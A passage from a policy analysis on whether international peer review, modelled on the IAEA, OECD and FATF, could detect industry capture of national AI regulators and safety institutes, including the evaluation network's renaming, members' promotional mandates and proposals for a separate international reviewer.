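Governments are in an even stronger position. A committee of officials from member countries approved and declassified the OECD's 2025 report on AI in government before publication, according to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*. Such approval is little more than a check when the report covers 200 uses of AI in public administration. But if a report found that one member's AI regulator had been captured, the same procedure would let that member bargain over the wording, unless the OECD adopted the bribery group's rule.

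The OECD would have to create such a system by mutual agreement, under Article 6 of its convention, so a single government could block it. A member that abstains is not bound by the decision but does not block it. Supporters of AI reviews could therefore try to persuade reluctant governments to abstain and begin reviews among the willing ones. This would leave the same gap in coverage that weakens the IAEA's record.

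The United States is the member whose consent would matter most, since many leading AI developers are American. At the United Nations in September 2025, a White House official rejected centralised international control of AI. A peer review without enforcement powers would be much weaker than central control, but the remark suggests that the US government would not welcome foreign examiners judging whether its AI oversight was too close to the industry. China, the other main home of advanced AI developers, belongs to neither the OECD nor the combined partnership on AI. It could in principle join a separate convention, as Brazil and South Africa joined the one on bribery, but American and Chinese officials would then be examining each other's oversight of an industry in which their countries compete.

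No government appears to have formally asked the OECD to review an AI regulator or safety institute for capture, so there are no official replies to weigh. A single assessment would be an easier first step than a treaty. Germany could ask the OECD to assess its Federal Network Agency once the agency has supervised AI companies for a year or two. The examiners would come from foreign regulators, German ministries would provide no money, and Germany would agree in advance to publication. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that German law left the agency too little independence in regulating energy networks, so the examiners would have a documented weakness to follow up. They should also ask for the files on cases where the agency investigated an AI company and then took no action.

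## Whether the network of AI safety institutes could review its own members

An OECD team reviewing an AI regulator would need experts in testing AI systems. Many of them work for AI safety institutes, the government offices that examine advanced AI and study its risks. Institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the EU formed a network in November 2024. They could in principle review one another, as nuclear regulators do, but the network has not taken on this task, and most of its members are not regulators.

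### From safety to measurement

The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes them as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions "to minimize harm". The members planned to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to include countries at all levels of development. They also hoped to "drive responsible innovation". The statement uses the word "adoption" only once, to refer to shared principles and practices rather than the use of AI.

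The emphasis changed a year later. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The trade news service MLex ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It called public trust "vital to AI adoption" and said adoption would bring jobs and help businesses grow. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that governments needed shared ways to understand AI to "build trust and support confident adoption".

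The network now aims for more firms and people to use AI. This aim is weaker than the IAEA's promotional mandate because no treaty imposes it. The members could drop it in their next announcement, but they could drop their commitment to safety just as easily.

The network's practical work seems to have changed less than its language. Members ran three rounds of joint tests between late 2024 and mid-2025. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. The later rounds covered how models behave in different languages and how to test AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

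In San Diego, members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, and explain their uncertainty. They did not agree on how much information evaluators should share. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how members completed their first full guidance around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Three institutes also published papers on open questions. Singapore's paper discussed how to test a complete AI system instead of only the model inside it, Canada's covered what evaluators should disclose, and France's covered what to prioritise when money and time are short.

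The guidance, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI systems they did not build. It covers automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. The members left out several kinds of test, including deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. They plan to give particular attention to agents next.

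The network does not appear to have met again by mid-November 2026, but it received some political support. On 9 November, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. They recognised that the network could help make "evaluation methods and results more comparable", but did not ask it to examine any government (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Four of the network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. The American and Chinese governments had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

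### What governments ask of their institutes

The network's members also take instructions from their own governments, and these matter more than joint announcements because the governments pay the staff. The American instructions are the clearest. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center must also represent American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

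Carvao (2025) described the reform as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A week before the announcement, Lutnick had said that people needed somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The centre applies the same priorities to the network. NIST, the American standards agency that hosts the centre, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

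The duty to oppose foreign regulation would create a more direct conflict for a reviewer than the IAEA's mandate does. IAEA staff must try to expand nuclear energy, but they are not instructed to resist safety rules. Suppose an American expert joined a team reviewing the EU's AI Office, which enforces rules on American companies. If the team found the office too lenient, the expert would have to recommend stricter treatment of firms that the US government wants to protect. The same expert might judge well whether a European office was too lenient with a European developer, since American companies would gain from equal treatment.

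In February 2025 the UK government also renamed its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, instead of bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced a partnership with the AI developer Anthropic on using AI in public services. The narrower remit need not make the institute more lenient, because testing whether models help with weapons or hacking can produce findings that developers would find very unwelcome. But the department that houses the institute also wants to work with the companies whose models the institute tests.

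The table compares seven members.

| Member | Where the office sits | Promotional aim nearby | Regulatory power | Dealings with developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Standards agency in the Commerce Department | To "enhance U.S. innovation" | None | Voluntary testing agreements |
| United Kingdom | DSIT | Public trust as a route to adoption | None | Voluntary access to models; DSIT also has partnerships with developers |
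| Japan | Agency under the economy ministry, METI | A 2025 law to promote AI research and use | None | Cooperation agreement with Anthropic |
| South Korea | Public research institute under the science ministry | An AI law that supports the industry as well as setting safety duties | None; the ministry enforces the law | Consortium with Korean companies |
| Singapore | University centre with government funding | A national strategy for wider use of AI | None | Voluntary testing |
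| Canada | Department for innovation and economic development | Growth through innovation | None | Voluntary code for companies, run by the department |
| EU | The European Commission's digital department | A 2025 strategy to increase the use of AI | The Commission can demand information, test general-purpose models and impose fines | Code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance |

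In all seven cases, the office shares a parent body or a government funder with people whose job is to encourage the use of AI. Japan's is under METI, the ministry that contained the country's nuclear regulator, NISA, before the Fukushima accident. The parallel is limited because NISA assessed licence applications, whereas Japan's AI institute cannot stop a company from doing anything. An institute without such powers can still serve developers instead of the public, for example by avoiding a test that a company would dislike, accepting access to a model too late to examine it properly, or describing a worrying result mildly.

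Relying on voluntary access may threaten the institutes more than their ministries' enthusiasm for AI does. A company that resents a harsh evaluation can offer less access next time, just as a government that resents a harsh IRRS report can decline to invite another mission. The AI Office is in a stronger position because EU law lets the Commission demand access. It is also the only one of the seven that a review designed for regulators would fit without much adjustment.

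A review limited to the institutes could miss where a government makes its decisions about AI. In October 2026 a new American task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, began work on voluntary commitments developers had made at the White House. Clayton said its members were "in dialogue with the frontier labs", according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. One member is developing procedures for companies to warn the government of breaches, and Clayton expects the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department to deal with wrongdoing. The Commerce Department had made its centre the industry's main point of contact only 16 months before the task force began work. Reviewers who visited only the centre might find that its testers were competent but learn little about whether anyone acted on their results.

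### What the network lacks

A review on the IAEA's model needs an agreed standard, and the network has none for independence. Members' plans to promote AI adoption would make one difficult to write. If they copied the IAEA's requirement of functional separation, most of them would have to explain why they sit inside a ministry that promotes AI. They might prefer a test based on conduct, under which an institute passes if nobody interferes with its results. The IAEA team that reviewed NISA in 2007 accepted that kind of reasoning too readily.

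Members might more easily agree on a narrower standard, under which a developer could not change an institute's findings or block their publication, and the institute would have to disclose the terms of its access. The Paris signatories call for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but they do not define independence. They also place evaluation under the oversight of national authorities without asking whether those authorities are independent.

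The network has a coordinator but no permanent secretariat. If the UK's institute did the work that IAEA staff do on an IRRS mission, it would help select the reviewers of its peers and, when its turn came, its own reviewers. Rotating the role would spread this conflict of interest among the members without removing it. The conflict would exist even if no government wanted to promote the use of AI.

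The group's small size also makes it hard to find reviewers who are not themselves under review. IRRS reviewers face this problem too, but they come from a much larger group of countries. With careful scheduling, ten institutes could still avoid returning favours directly. If each review team had one expert from each of four other members, a full round of ten reviews would need 40 pairings of a reviewing institute with a host. Ten members form 45 pairs, so no two institutes would have to review each other. With five reviewing institutes per team, there would be 50 pairings, and at least five pairs would have to review each other.

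Even with the smaller teams, one institute could still go easy on a second because the second is due to review an ally of the first. Including outside experts, such as auditors or medicines regulators, would reduce the risk further. Four reviewers is also a small team by IRRS standards, although an institute that only tests AI has fewer functions to examine than a nuclear regulator.

Secrecy would be a more serious obstacle to the procedure. Institutes see unreleased models and company secrets, and some of their tests concern weapons. Foreign reviewers might not be allowed to read the files that would show whether an institute had given in to a developer. Canada's institute argues in its paper for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive details, such as data on chemical and biological hazards or methods for defeating a model's safeguards. That is sensible, but an institute could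 also use the exception to hide a result that embarrassed a company. To check for this, reviewers would need developers' consent and security clearance, which some governments would probably refuse.

Members have done more to close the gap in publication than any other gap. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If the four members that signed carry this out, outsiders could compare what different institutes found in the same model. An institute that regularly reported fewer dangers than the others would stand out, even without a formal review. This would be a reason to investigate but not proof of capture, because the institute might have had less money, computing power or access.

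The Paris commitments could also give reviewers confidential reports from staff, a source that IRRS teams largely lack. Governments promised confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. If governments opened these channels to staff of the institutes and regulators, someone who knew that a minister had asked for a softer finding could report it. However, the official receiving the report might work for the same minister, so reviewers would need access to the reports.

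### What the institutes could do better than other reviewers

The strongest argument for using the network is that its members could rerun at least some of a host institute's tests on the same model. An IRRS team, by contrast, does not reinspect a reactor to see whether the regulator missed something.

Such a check would be useful because the result of an AI test depends heavily on how much effort testers put into capability elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. The NAAIMES guidance warns that evaluators who do this badly can greatly misjudge a model. To take an invented example, an institute might use a model's default settings and report that it completed 20 of 100 hacking tasks. A second institute might give the same model better tools and several attempts and find that it completed 60. The reviewers would then know that the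 published result was falsely reassuring, but not whether the cause was inexperience, lack of time or a wish to please the developer.

The records might help reviewers distinguish between these causes. The network advises evaluators who repeatedly adjust a test to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. If an institute followed this advice, reviewers could see whether its staff stopped adjusting the test when the results stopped improving or when a company objected, which is better evidence than the team in Tokyo had in 2007.

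The network's agreed methods do not yet cover the areas where leniency would matter most. The guidance excludes the interpretation of results, so an institute could follow it when running a test and still describe a dangerous result as manageable. It also excludes attempts to defeat safeguards and most problems specific to testing agents. Reviewers could still examine work in these areas, but they could not cite an agreed rule that the institute had broken. The planned guidance on agents would fill part of this gap.

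Several institutes also deal with the same few developers, so a reviewer from one of them could tell whether the institute under review had accepted worse terms than others had. A general auditor would struggle to judge whether five days of access to a new model was normal or a sign that the developer had dictated the timetable.

However, the same companies could influence the reviewers. A French nuclear inspector who criticises India's regulator has little to fear from India's power company, but an AI tester who reports that another country's institute is too close to a developer may need access to that developer's next model for tests at home. This pressure would exist even if no government were trying to promote AI adoption. Legal powers to demand access, like those in the EU, would be the most direct protection against it.

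The institutes' staff have worked together on joint tests and have met regularly since 2024, and the resulting trust might make a host more willing to share sensitive material. But familiarity can also make reviewers reluctant to criticize, as the courteous treatment of NISA's ministry by its foreign peers suggests, and the staff need each other's cooperation for their ordinary work.

Supporters could also answer the charge of promotional bias by arguing that good measurement makes adoption possible. AISI writes that trust in AI and adoption of it both depend on a shared understanding of why systems behave as they do. On this view, an institute that rates a model too highly undermines its government's aim of promoting adoption, because firms will buy the model, find that it fails, and stop trusting the institute.

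This argument is convincing where the buyer suffers from a bad test. A company that uses AI to sort job applications wants to know how often the system rejects good candidates, and the network's guidance discusses this kind of choice. The argument is weaker for dangers to other people. If a model can help a criminal attack a hospital's computers, a firm that uses the same model to write sales letters may lose nothing. Accurate information about the danger could also slow adoption by prompting stricter rules. An institute that measured its success by adoption would therefore have good reason to test quality honestly but less reason to look hard for misuse, unless its officials worried that a severe incident could damage confidence in AI.

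### Proposals for a separate reviewer

The most developed alternative to a review by the institutes is the International AI Organization, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* in 2023, before the network existed. It would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI systems. A country would receive a certificate if its government's oversight of civilian AI met international standards. Other countries would pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict exports of AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

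Under the proposal, international certifiers would mainly assess the quality of each country's regulator. A country with good laws but a captured regulator should fail if the certifiers look beyond the laws. Trager and colleagues drew on existing bodies that assess states, including ICAO, whose auditors score governments on aviation safety. States would enforce the standards through trade, so the organisation would not need the power to punish anyone.

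The threat of lost trade would give governments a reason to take part, but it could also make the certifiers reluctant to refuse certification. In the earlier numerical example, the reviewer's loss was 10 for missing a captured regulator and 2 for wrongly criticising a sound one. A reviewer with no promotional goal then criticised once the chance of capture passed 17 per cent. If a wrongful refusal shut a country out of important markets, the loss from a false alarm might be 8, which would raise the threshold to 8/18, or 44 per cent. A certifier with no interest in promoting AI could therefore become nearly as lenient as the reviewer that wanted to promote the technology, whose threshold was 50 per cent.

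Graded findings would reduce this problem. Certifiers could publish criticisms of a regulator's independence early and give the government time to respond, with trade restrictions only after repeated failure. Certifiers would also need protection from pressure by large economies, since refusing a certificate to the United States or China would hurt the countries that had to carry out the restrictions.

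Other proposals would give the institutes more power. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, published in 2025 by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, recommends a treaty for AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the models, the developers' security and their management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would then be close to regulators, and companies would have far more reason to influence them, so a separate check on the institutes' independence would matter more than it does now.

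In September 2026, the president of Finland and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took up the idea of an international institution. They called for one that could set standards, make verification possible and bring countries together when AI systems reached certain capabilities. The call had the support of 22 leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission, so the leaders of at least half of the network's members backed it. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as reported in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

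In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents, which the scientists thought governments should eventually make public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). But a few days earlier the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems.

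People who compare a future AI body to the IAEA are usually thinking of its weapons inspections, not its reviews of regulators. Neither the leaders nor the scientists asked for a body to review national authorities. But a body that verified developers' claims itself could produce unusually good evidence about those authorities. If its inspectors found that a company had ignored a safety rule for a year, they could ask why the national regulator had not noticed. A register of incidents would also let reviewers check whether an institute had tested the system involved and what it had reported.

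Governments would be letting such inspectors into some of their most valuable companies. They refused to give the IAEA a comparable power over the safety of nuclear plants, even though the IAEA had something to offer them in return.

### Whether members would need something in return

A body that reviewed AI regulators could not easily repeat the IAEA's bargain, in which states accepted weapons inspections in exchange for help with nuclear technology. Governments can already get AI without an international agency, because companies sell AI services in most of the world and some developers publish models that anyone can download.

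Poorer countries lack the money, computing power and trained staff to test the AI systems they import. The leaders who signed the September call wanted every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, so that differences in who benefits from AI would not widen. The network had made a similar offer in 2024, when it promised to share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development. Such help would attract members without committing the body to spreading AI. The IAEA's technical cooperation already includes safety work, so helping governments regulate can be part of such a bargain.

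Even this help could bias a review, because finding that a regulator was captured would reflect badly on the body that trained it, much as a poor score for Saudi Arabia would have reflected badly on the World Bank's advice. To limit the problem, the body could have separate staff for training and reviewing, and ask experts with no part in the training to write the findings.

The Financial Action Task Force, another of the models for Trager's proposal, gets governments to cooperate without offering promotion in return. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Officials from other countries and international bodies assess how well a government applies the task force's standards, and the task force publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks treat the listed countries more cautiously, so governments try to stay off the lists. The standards also require the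 national unit that receives reports of suspicious payments to be operationally independent, so assessors already make judgements similar to those an AI reviewer would have to make.

Banks respond to these lists because a payment from a country with weak controls can expose them to penalties. An AI reviewer would also need others to act on its verdicts. Large customers might do so if insurers charged more for AI systems from countries with poor oversight, or if the EU made a good review a condition of easier access to its market. Unlike a promotional duty, this arrangement would give the reviewer no reason to want AI to spread, although companies and governments would press it for favourable verdicts.

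The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, would be the hardest countries to attract because they do not need help with testing and do not depend on an international body for AI. Each might accept some mutual checking to learn how the other supervises its companies, but both governments would probably want to control what reviewers saw. Until they joined, the reviewer could examine the EU's AI Office and the national authorities that supervise how firms use AI, and report whether those authorities were willing to act against American and Chinese companies. It could not see how the American and Chinese governments treated the same companies at home.
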